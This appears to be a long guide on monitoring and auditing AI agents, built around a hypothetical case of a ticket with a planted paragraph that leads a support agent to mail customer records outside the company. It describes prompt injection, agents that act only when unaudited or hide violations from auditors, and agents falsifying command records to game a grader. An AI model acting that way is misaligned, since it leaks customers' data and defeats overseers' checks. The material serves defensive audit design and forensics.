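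Figures from real use look better. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches a company's agents and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers after two automated stages. Of those sessions, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, and 49% were false alarms. The harmless ones were mostly tests by the company's own security staff, and the false alarms came largely from long sessions, such as the analysis of big software projects. Leaked passwords and similar data were relatively common at this company, which makes high precision easier to reach. These percentages don't measure how much misuse the system missed.

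A company also has to decide whether to count flagged calls or flagged tasks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of calls and found at least one flag in 59% of complete tasks. If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but they tended to cluster in the same tasks. Reviewers should therefore receive one alarm per task with all its flags attached. In Ana's case, that would also show events 4 and 6 together.

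False alarms do more harm than wasting reviewers' time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) studied regulators who use AI to monitor firms. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, they conclude that once human reviewers are the bottleneck, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Overworked staff also add exceptions to silence noisy rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines how these exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. An exception such as "ignore mail from the support agent" would hide event 6 and every leak like it, so each exception should be narrow and have an expiry date.

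### How often to review, and what to sample

Programs can run sequence rules, reconciliation and canary checks every few minutes using few resources. A person should read the alarms at least once a day. Reading them only on Fridays can delay detection by up to a week.

Reading tasks at random is a poor way to find rare misuse. If the million calls make up 200,000 tasks and the 20 misuses fall in 20 different tasks, a reviewer who reads 500 random tasks a month has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. At ten minutes per task, the review takes 83 hours. If all 20 misuses are among the 10,000 tasks in which an agent read customer data and sent mail outside the company, picking the 500 at random from that group raises the chance to 64%.

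*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of risk-weighted sampling and allows for reviewers who make mistakes. If an auditor checks m of n items and recognises a fault with probability d, the chance of finding a given fault within c audits is

```
1 − (1 − d·m/n)ᶜ
```

An auditor who checks 8 of 20 items and recognises 80% of faults has a 0.32 probability of finding a given fault in one audit and 0.686 over three. Automated checks can raise these probabilities with almost no extra work. This calculation assumes that the fault stays in place between audits, so it suits a wrong setting better than a single email.

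The company should still draw some of the sample at random from all tasks, because a random draw can find kinds of misuse that nobody wrote a rule for. The random draw also gives a rough limit on how much misuse the other methods miss. However, if 500 random tasks contain no misuse, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow 1,200 misuses a month.

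The agent must not learn which tasks somebody will check. In the main example of *Blindfold* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and the agent forwards a confidential code only in sessions that nobody is auditing, so every audited session looks clean. The agent needs no motive of its own, since an injected instruction to act only when no check is running is enough. The risk is greatest when the audit happens during the task, for instance at an approval step. A company that reviews logs can avoid it by waiting until tasks have finished before choosing which ones to check.

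### When more audits lead to better concealment

More frequent audits can lower the chance of catching an agent that breaks the rules. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. More auditing deters some violations, but agents that still break the rules hide their actions more thoroughly.

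Suppose a company audits 10% of tasks, and ten agents misuse their access openly, each with a 10% chance of being caught. When the company audits 30%, only four still misuse their access, but they hide it so well that an auditor recognises one case in five. Their chance of being caught falls to 30% × 20% = 6%. Misuse has fallen, but the company is also less likely to find what remains. From the number of alarms alone, it could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from better hiding.

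Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance which tasks will be audited, and the penalty can be made large enough. If an agent can erase the evidence and loses less by doing so than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type. The remaining options are to make concealment harder or to reduce the agent's gain from the violation, for instance by giving it credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution.

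Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face attack. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some worked out ways to falsify a record of commands. OpenAI's grader made no such check. In their reading, the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, but the penalty and the timing failed. The penalty could take away no more than an agent's credit for its task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which gave the agents something to learn.

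This model is theoretical and comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, which does not test how real agents respond to audits. It assumes that the agent understands the odds and acts on them. The evidence from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* is mixed on that point: a warning of review deterred one model in the registered experiment, while a sentence stating the rule worked on all of them. Telling an agent plainly what it may not do takes little effort and should come before any attempt to deter it with warnings.

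The model also fits Ana's case only in part. Its penalty is part of the training objective, which the AI provider writes and her company cannot change. Her agent did not weigh the risk of an audit, but the stranger who wrote the ticket might, and could add an instruction to delete the traces. Her company does control the other two conditions, which are whether the evidence survives and when the company draws its samples.

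## How to reconstruct an incident and establish who was responsible

Suppose the sequence rule flags Ana's task overnight, and a reviewer opens the alarm at 09:10 on Tuesday, the morning after the leak. Someone now has to stop the agent, find out what it did and why, warn the right people and decide who should answer for it. The company's ordinary incident plan may be a poor guide, partly because the most important evidence in this case is a paragraph in a support ticket. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that such plans assume systems that behave predictably and leave evidence in familiar places, such as system logs and disk images.

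### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

The reviewer should first write down the time, because legal deadlines may run from it, and then have the agent's credential revoked. AI Investigations (2026), a website with guides for investigators, recommends revoking credentials at the services that accept them. Deleting the credential from the agent's machine would leave any copy of it valid. The site also advises suspending the agent's process instead of ending it, since ending it would erase whatever it holds in memory.

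*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds blocking outgoing traffic and freezing the queue of waiting tasks. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests limiting the agent to read-only tools as a milder option and says containment should be reversible. Read-only tools would have stopped event 6, but the agent could still have collected customer records, so Ana's company should revoke all of the agent's access until it knows what happened.

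Next, the company extends the retention period of the relevant log files and copies the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other items to preserve or fingerprint with a hash, including the model version, the startup instructions, the tool descriptions, the agent's memory, its search indexes and the policy settings. If an administrator edits the agent's instructions on Tuesday afternoon, investigators may be unable to find out how Monday's agent would have reacted to the ticket. Replacing the model doesn't necessarily end the incident, because a planted instruction may survive in the agent's memory.

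Nobody should ask the agent for an explanation at this stage. AI Investigations warns that the agent's answer can contaminate both the record and the investigator's recollection. Investigators should also log their own actions, with times and names, so that later readers can tell them apart from the agent's.

### Building a timeline from independent recorders

Before relying on any entry, the investigator recomputes the hashes and compares them with the checkpoints the witness holds. This check can matter for the order of events as well as their content. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who doubts that a person approved an action before an agent carried it out. An entry that fails the check should stay in the file, marked as unreliable, and the investigator should look for the same event in another recorder's log.

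The timeline then combines the entries from the identity service, the tool gateway, the database and the mail gateway. Their clocks may differ. Suppose the tool gateway records the mail leaving at 10:42:07, while the mail gateway records it arriving at 10:42:04. A message can't arrive before it leaves, so the clocks differ by at least three seconds. The investigator should keep both times as recorded and use the parent IDs and the message number, 88213, to order the events.

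Each statement in the timeline also needs a label, either "recorded" or "inferred". A reader can check a recorded finding against a particular log entry. An inferred finding is a conclusion the investigator draws from several entries, and somebody else might draw a different one.

| Finding | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asked the agent to summarise and close ticket 5127 | Recorded | Entry for event 1 |
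| The identity service issued the agent a credential to act for Ana | Recorded | Identity service's log, event 2 |
| The agent read the ticket, planted paragraph included | Recorded | Tool gateway, event 3; hash matches the saved ticket |
| The agent received 40 customer records | Recorded | Tool gateway and database log agree on event 4 |
| The policy check allowed the mail | Recorded | Tool gateway, event 5 |
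| The mail server accepted the 40 records for delivery to r.cole@outside.example | Recorded | Both gateways, event 6 |
| The agent closed the ticket and reported only that work to Ana | Recorded | Entries for events 7 and 8 |
| Ana did not want the mail | Inferred | Her request mentions none; she confirms this when asked |
| The planted paragraph prompted the query and the mail | Inferred | Order of events; the address appears only in the ticket |
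| The person who filed the ticket controls the outside address | Inferred | The paragraph asks for mail to that address |
| Somebody opened the attachment | Not established | Acceptance by a server does not show that anyone read the message |

### Tracing the mail back to the text that prompted it

To find the cause of event 6, the investigator works backwards. The context provenance field for the mail lists two things the agent had read, ticket 5127 and the result of the customer query. The recipient's address appears only in the ticket. The query result cannot have prompted the agent's actions, because the agent had already decided to run the query before it saw the result, and it had read only the ticket by then. The paragraph in the ticket contains a request for exactly what the agent then did.

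This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the investigator should still try to rule out other explanations. The agent might have kept an instruction in its memory from an earlier ticket, or Ana might have asked for a customer list earlier in the same conversation. Reading the saved memory and the whole conversation settles both points. It's harder to identify the author of the paragraph, because the ticket form holds whatever name he typed and the address he connected from may belong to someone else.

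### Searching other sessions and listing the exposed data

The first incident a company notices is often not the first that happened. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the research lab Transluce traced AI agents' activity back to 6 March 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators should therefore search the logs back to the day the company introduced the agent, or to the oldest surviving entry, and include other agents that read the same tickets.

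Searching for the planted wording and for r.cole@outside.example will find exact repeats, but an attacker may change both, so the investigator should also run the sequence rule over all past tasks. This search can be worthwhile even if it finds few incidents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The company should also count the tickets in which the agent read planted text and ignored it, because they show that someone was trying to manipulate the agent.

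For each session it finds, the company lists the records the agent read, the records it sent, and the details they contained. In Ana's case, the agent read and sent the same 40 customers' records. If it had read 40 records and sent only 12 of them, the company would have 12 disclosures to report and 28 other records to account for. The company should reconstruct the details as they stood at 10:42 on Monday, because a customer may have changed address since.

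Missing evidence makes the list of possibly exposed records longer. Without an entry for event 4 or a copy of the attachment, the company would have to include every record the credential could reach. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, an October 2026 report on OpenAI agents by the security company Asymmetric Security, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues concluded from public data that missing evidence made it impossible to rule out access to sensitive data.

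### Notifying people within the deadline

Notification is the last step in this procedure, but the time limit for it starts running near the beginning. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell those people as well, without undue delay. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend the 72 hours to 96, so a company should check the current limit.

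If Ana's company counts cautiously from the moment the reviewer opened the alarm, its 72-hour GDPR deadline is 09:10 on Friday. It may still be searching old tickets then, but the GDPR allows it to supply information in stages. It can report the recorded findings first, label its inferences and state which searches are still running. A company that had lost personal data covered by the GDPR could not spend weeks validating the facts before reporting, the way OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

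If the company has customers in the United States, state laws may also apply, such as those under which Meta wrote to Maine and Nebraska. If the company handles the data on behalf of another business, the GDPR requires it to tell that business without undue delay. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. According to *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), the report must also characterise any causal link between the system and the harm that is established or reasonably likely. The provider of a high-risk system such as the recruiter's CV scorer would therefore need more than a list of events.

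### Why the chain of delegation does not assign blame

Responsibility often runs along a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (an add-on for a particular kind of task), a tool and an outside service. Nian and colleagues warn against tracing responsibility only as far as the component that carried out the action. In their example, agent A hands a task to agent B, whose add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log records only B's call, B looks responsible, and nobody can see that A started the task or that the software chose the add-on while running.

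Even a complete chain shows only how work and authority passed from one party to the next. In Ana's case, it runs from Ana to the agent, the mail tool and the mail server. She gave a reasonable instruction, and the mail server delivered a valid message. The chain leaves out both the stranger who wrote the paragraph and the manager who approved an agent that could read strangers' text, look up any customer and send mail outside the company.

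Assigning blame requires asking what each party knew, could have foreseen and could have prevented. If a security review in spring had recommended limiting the agent to one customer per ticket, and the manager had rejected the limit to save time, he would bear more of the blame, but Monday's log entries would be the same. The investigator would find that decision in meeting minutes and emails.

### Grading the evidence for each claim

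HANSARD, a design that Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, separates causes, responsibility and accountability. Causes are the events that brought the harm about. Responsibility is each agent's share of the harm. Accountability concerns the people and organisations the agents acted for, and depends on what they could foresee and control. Each claim has a tier, which limits what an investigator may conclude from the evidence. The last column applies the tiers to Ana's case.

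| Tier | Evidence | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account of the trace | A hypothesis | The ticket may have prompted the mail |
| E1 | Sealed records from one witness, with proof that nobody changed them or left entries out | A description of what the system recorded, and advice on repairs | The agent mailed 40 records to an outside address |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test the cause | A claim of causation | The planted paragraph caused the mail |
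| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | A claim that names a principal | A named company is answerable for the mail |

The tiers describe kinds of evidence and don't translate into percentages. An E1 description can be practically certain, while the E2 claim about the same event is still open to doubt.

To reach E2, the investigator runs the agent again in a copy of its environment, with recorded tool results in place of real ones so that no mail goes out. HANSARD defines the effect of an event or agent X as

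```
v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | X removed)
```

Suppose the agent tries to send the mail in 19 of 20 replays with the planted paragraph and in none of 20 without it. The effect is 0.95, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.70. HANSARD requires that lower end to exceed a threshold that the investigator declares with the finding. With a threshold of 0.5, the company could claim that the paragraph caused the mail.

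Removal has a weakness as a test when several agents could do the same harm. If agent A sends the mail and agent B would have sent it had A been missing, removing A changes nothing, and neither does removing B. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this "attribution laundering". Their remedy has two parts. The investigator can repeat the test for A while holding B to what it did on the day, which was nothing, and then A's effect appears. The investigator can also compare the effect of removing all agents together with the sum of their separate effects:

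```
ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)
```

The next table shows this calculation for two agents, along with the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. HANSARD uses the Shapley value to assign responsibility.

| Arrangement | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | ρ | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent could send the mail alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
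| A fetches the records and B mails them | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

Although the shares are equal, the two arrangements need different repairs. In the first, the company would have had to restrict both agents to prevent the leak, while in the second, restricting either one would have been enough. The value of ρ distinguishes the two cases, but it does not show intent, because a company that runs a spare agent for reliability has the same structure as one that wants to spread the blame.

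Preparations made before the incident also limit what an investigator can claim. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. Witnessed channels, saved replay settings and declared thresholds make E1 and E2 possible, and E3 also needs standing arrangements with other organisations. Ana's two gateways have different administrators but the same management, so they would probably count as one witness for E3. A company can accept responsibility for its own agent without any of these preparations, but the stricter standard protects a party that disputes the accusation.

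HANSARD is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a working system. Sardianos and colleagues call the validity of replays its largest gap. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, Tuesday's replay may run on a different model from the one involved in Monday's leak, and the investigator should then withhold the E2 claim. Sardianos and colleagues also decline to produce verdicts, citing a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. Even without the mathematics, an investigator can use the tiers to avoid concluding that "Ana's company is to blame" from evidence that shows only that "the agent sent the mail".

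### What investigators can recover when logs are missing

If the agent's log is gone, the mail server's entry and the ticket may survive, but investigators could only hypothesize that the two are linked.

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance after somebody has pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. An auditor who holds the keys can later measure which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

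*Auditable Agents*, the paper by Nian and colleagues that proposed checking rules against recorded fields, uses these experiments as its evidence on missing logs. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, the researchers stripped all agent names from the transcript of a failed task and asked a language model to name the agent responsible. The model named the right agent in 0% to 4.2% of cases without the hidden patterns, depending on how it went through the transcript, and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them.

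That is a real gain, but the answer was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time. The task is difficult even with complete transcripts of the same marked text, where the model was right in only 33% to 54% of cases. With the names removed, it found the exact step where things went wrong in 4% to 15% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% without the patterns. Results like these can suggest where to look first, but they don't justify accusing anyone.

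The method also works only if every agent was using its key when it wrote the text, and heavy rewriting wears the pattern away. The researchers did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the pattern. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check whether an agent followed a rule or repair a falsified record, and that their evidence comes from tools they developed themselves. The method would not help Ana's company, because her case involves only one agent, and the recipient of an email cannot be determined from its surviving text, "ticket summarised and closed".

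### Language models as forensic readers

An investigator with thousands of log entries will want to give them to a language model. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this works on 64 cases from simulated banking tasks. In each case, an agent had taken an action, such as a payment, and the researchers had asked it to use short labels such as "in-3" to cite the inputs it relied on. A separate table linked each label to a record.

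Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read the saved evidence. They were asked which earlier records contained a particular value, such as the payee's account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. Answering the second question often requires the table, because "in-3" could refer to any of several inputs. In 28 of the 64 cases, a reader without the table should have answered that the evidence was insufficient.

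| Reader and evidence | Supported answer | Correctly declined | Unsupported claim | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The figures are for the 28 cases that needed the table, and a few answers given with the table were wrong in other ways. Sonnet read the logs well even without the table, finding every record that contained the value in all 64 cases. It then filled in the missing link with good guesses.

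A correct guess is not a finding unless a reader can check it against a record. Yun and colleagues could count 22 right answers because they held the complete records. An investigator without the table would have 26 equally confident claims, four of them wrong, and no way to tell which four. An employee accused on the basis of one of those claims could ask which record proves it, and there would be none. In one case Sonnet gave the same answer, word for word, with and without the table. Only the answer given with the table was a finding, because a reader could look up the label and check it.

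A second model's agreement doesn't solve this. In 11 of the 64 cases, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so an investigator who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11. A short program that matched text and looked up labels did work, answering correctly or correctly declining to answer in all 64 cases, with and without the table.

The study covers only one simulated bank and 13 kinds of task, each model answered once per condition, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one. Supplying the table did not improve results in the other 36 cases, where both models kept making mistakes. A citation records only what the agent said it relied on, which may not be what led it to act.

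This is a reason for Ana's company to keep the table that links labels to records alongside the log. A language model can still draft the timeline and suggest leads. The company should require an entry number for every statement in the draft, have a program check that the entry exists and contains the stated value, and leave the statement marked as unresolved if either check fails.

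## How to test whether the logging works

Suppose a manager at Ana's company has to accept or reject a supplier's logging system. In a demonstration, the manager will see entries appear as the agent works, but won't learn which actions leave no entry, whether an administrator could change the log, or how long a leak would go unnoticed.

### Five dimensions and their measures

Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each has two measures.

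| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; average share of the necessary fields kept for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as a refusal, a retry or an approval, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide; time from a violation until the log is sufficient to establish it |
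| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the executor back to the principal; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the whole log |

Ana's task included four tool calls, events 3, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose the log has no entry for the customer query, and the entry for the mail lacks the recipient and the attachment, two of the four fields it needs. The two measures of action recoverability are then

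```
share of actions recorded = 3/4             = 0.75
average share of fields   = (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83
```

The company could not tell which records the agent obtained or where it sent them, despite a score of 0.83. The manager should therefore set a separate requirement for each kind of action that matters, such as outgoing mail, rather than accept an average.

The time measure for policy checkability ends when the log contains enough to establish the violation, even if nobody has looked. It is easily confused with the detection delay, which ends when someone notices the violation. In the Medicare case, the time to checkability may have been very short, although OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice.

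The levels of integrity are:

- **Level 0, none:** people can change entries without leaving any sign.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed:** digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

A higher level is not always safer. Write-once storage (Level 1) preserves an entry that someone could delete from a chained file (Level 2). At Level 3, an operator who holds the signing key can still shorten the log and sign it again. The scale does not cover checkpoints held by a witness, so the manager has to ask for those separately.

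Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when seven of these measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they give no guidance on how high to set them. Calculating the share of actions recorded also requires the total number of actions the agent took, which an incomplete log doesn't show. A tester can get this number by carrying out a known set of actions.

### What the survey of six projects counted

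Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects as evidence that agent software is poorly prepared for audits. The projects were OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which looks for risky patterns in code and settings without running them. It reported 617 security findings, rated 269 of them (44%) critical, and placed 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

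None of the 617 findings measures a log. A system with unchecked tools could still produce trustworthy records if the recorder is separate from the agent, although Nian and colleagues argue that it cannot. A gateway can record a harmful command as accurately as a harmless one, and a project with no findings might keep no log at all.

The 617 findings also include an unknown number of false alarms. On a benchmark with 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. A later version produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, the agent framework used in *Agents of Chaos*, and automatic sorting marked 615 as likely false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026) adds that a flaw found by reading code may be impossible to trigger in a real run. It is safest to treat the 617 findings as places to inspect.

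*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the agent's own software, and found none. Three frameworks kept only an append-only log written by that software, and the other thirteen kept neither kind of record. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

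### What the 8.3 milliseconds include

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured the delay from checking tool calls before they run. Their system intercepts each call and sends it to a gateway, which allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The system also keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Ana's four calls would take about 33 milliseconds longer, which she would not notice because the model takes seconds to respond.

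The timing covers extracting the call, the round trip to the gateway, classification and the policy check. Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the log entry among the steps they timed, although Nian and colleagues present 8.3 milliseconds as the time needed for checks with tamper-evident records. The test used a local deployment, so a gateway in another city would add network time. Calls were made one after another, so the test doesn't show how the system performs with many agents at once. When a call needs human approval, the agent can wait up to five minutes.

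Low delay does not show that the log is complete, and the system does not cover calls made outside the software it instruments. It blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and stopped six of 500 harmless calls, but neither result measures missing entries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner and this gateway are their own group's tools and that they have not fully audited any single system. The figures are a reason to think such a gateway is practical, but the manager still has to test the one on offer.

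### Six acceptance tests

Before testing, the manager can ask the supplier to complete the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose. The card has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Zhao advises buyers to also ask who writes each record and whether the buyer can obtain it. The manager can then check the supplier's answers.

The time limits in this table are suggestions that a company should adapt.

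| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Use the agent's identity against the log | Every attempt to read, add, change or delete entries, alter settings or stop the recorder fails, and the attempts appear in a log |
| Alter copies of the log | The untouched copy verifies and every altered copy fails |
| Stop the recorder | The agent can send or change nothing, an alarm reaches a person within five minutes, and the log later marks the gap |
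| Carry out known actions by every route | Each action has an entry with all required fields, or the company has closed the route |
| Ask fixed questions about a past incident | The log answers every question the company has marked as essential, and each answer cites an entry |
| Plant harmless misuse | Reviewers report it within one working day |

### Testing the log's protection

In the first test, the tester signs in with the agent's credential on the agent's machine and tries each forbidden operation on a test log. A command can also fail because it was mistyped, so the tester should run the same commands beforehand under an identity that has the necessary rights. The test should also cover permissions the agent inherits from a group and any credential it can read from a file.

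Dai and colleagues enforced a similar separation in 84 runs. The agent's software could connect to the outside only through a recording server. That server and the recorder of processes and files used separate database roles. No outside connection that bypassed the server succeeded in any run.

For the second test, the tester makes several copies of the log and changes each one differently:

1. Change the recipient of one email.
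2. Delete an entry from the middle.
3. Delete the last three entries.
4. Change an entry and recompute every later hash.
5. Shorten the log and sign it again with the operator's key.

The verification program must compare each copy with a checkpoint from the witness, because the last three changes can leave the log internally consistent. In the Flight Recorder tests, the hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry. The tester should also alter an entry written since the newest checkpoint, to see how much of the end of the log is unprotected.

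Reading the log cannot replace verifying it. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 agent records. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones.

The third test should cover several kinds of failure, because a system that handles a stopped process may not handle a full disk. The tester should end the recorder's process, fill its disk and cut its connection to storage, each time asking the agent to send a test email. The tester should check the mail server to see whether each email was sent, since the agent might report a success or a refusal that did not occur.

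### Testing for missing entries

For the fourth test, the tester lists every way the agent can act, including the tool gateway, built-in tools, shell commands, sub-agents, background scripts and direct use of a credential. The tester then sends an email with a unique subject by each route and checks that every subject appears in the log. A script should make these calls directly, because a model asked to use one tool may use another. The agent should then repeat the actions in normal use.

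The test should also include failed and unusual calls. Dai and colleagues ran the programming agent SWE-agent unmodified and found that its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, the software rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining record looked orderly. A tester who tried only single, valid calls would have missed the fault.

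The comparison should run in both directions, to find actions that have no entry and entries that have no matching action and may be invented. Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before the runs, and the method detected 64 of 66 altered records. The check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of 84 unaltered records. One of the two misses was a change to the final tool result, which doesn't appear in the model's traffic because it never goes back to the model. A company that records only that traffic would also miss such a change.

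This test covers only the routes on the list. The company should repeat it after each change to the agent's tools or software, since the change may open a new route.

### Asking questions about a past incident

For the fifth test, the company picks an old incident or an invented one such as Ana's, and gives the log to someone who was not involved. A colleague writes the questions and the correct answers beforehand. For Ana's case, these would do:

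1. Who asked for the task, and in what words?
2. What had the agent read before it sent the mail?
3. Which customers' records did it obtain?
4. Who received them?
5. Which version of which rule allowed the mail?
6. Did a person approve it?
7. Did the agent do the same in other tasks?
8. Has anyone changed the log since?

The company counts the questions the log cannot answer, because no later analysis can check a rule that depends on a field the log did not record. Which questions go unanswered matters more than how many. A log that answers six of the eight questions but not 3 and 4 should fail, because the company would not know whom to warn.

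Zhao outlines a harder version, which nobody has yet reported running. The tester deletes fields or whole records from a copy and checks whether the reader notices that the answer can no longer be determined. If the tester removes the approval log, the right answer to question 6 is that the remaining records don't show whether anyone approved the action. A reader who answers "nobody approved it" has made an accusation based on a missing record, so the tester should count such errors separately from unanswered questions.

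### Planting misuse without telling the reviewers

The sixth test is a drill for both the people and the software. The tester fills a few customer records with invented details, sets up an outside address that the company controls, and plants a ticket asking the agent to mail those records there. If the agent ignores the ticket, the tester should send the mail with the agent's credential and tools, because the drill measures detection, not the model's resistance to injection.

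One or two managers must know about the drill so they can stop the reviewers from taking a real support desk offline or notifying a regulator. Detection time runs from the first unauthorised read until a reviewer reports the misuse. Drills should vary in size and method, include some oversteps without planted text, and sometimes begin on a Friday evening.

If nobody reports the misuse by the deadline, the company records a miss and keeps it in the results, because leaving it out would make the average delay look too short.

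The tester should also find out what caused each miss. If the log held the mail but no rule flagged it, the company can write a better rule. If a rule flagged it and nobody read the alarm, the company needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms. If the log did not record the mail, the company has reason to reject the logging system until the supplier fixes it.

### How little a few drills prove

Suppose reviewers detect all 20 of 20 planted misuses. If the true miss rate is q and the drills are independent, the chance of a perfect result in n drills is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

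```
(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For n = 20, q is about 14%. Reviewers who miss one leak in seven would still have nearly a 5% chance of a perfect score. q is the exact one-sided bound that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 and that Scholz (2007) derives. The table gives the bound for other numbers of drills, with no misses and with one miss.

| Drills | Highest miss rate if reviewers detect all | Highest miss rate if they miss one |
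|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the company needs 59 drills without a miss, or 93 if it allows one. It should choose the number of drills beforehand, because adding drills until the result looks good lowers the confidence below 95%.

At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years, and the company would probably have replaced the agent's model several times by then. If the company ran them all in a week, reviewers might start to assume that every alarm was a drill. The calculation also covers only misuse similar to what the tester planted. Repeating Ana's leak 59 times would mostly test one sequence rule and reveal little about deleted tickets.

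Tests without people take much less effort to repeat. A script can send 10,000 numbered test emails overnight from several processes at once. If the log contains all of them, the recorder's loss rate under those conditions is below 0.03% at the same confidence. A company can therefore require near-perfect recording before it accepts a supplier's system, but a handful of drills can only expose serious weaknesses in its own reviews.
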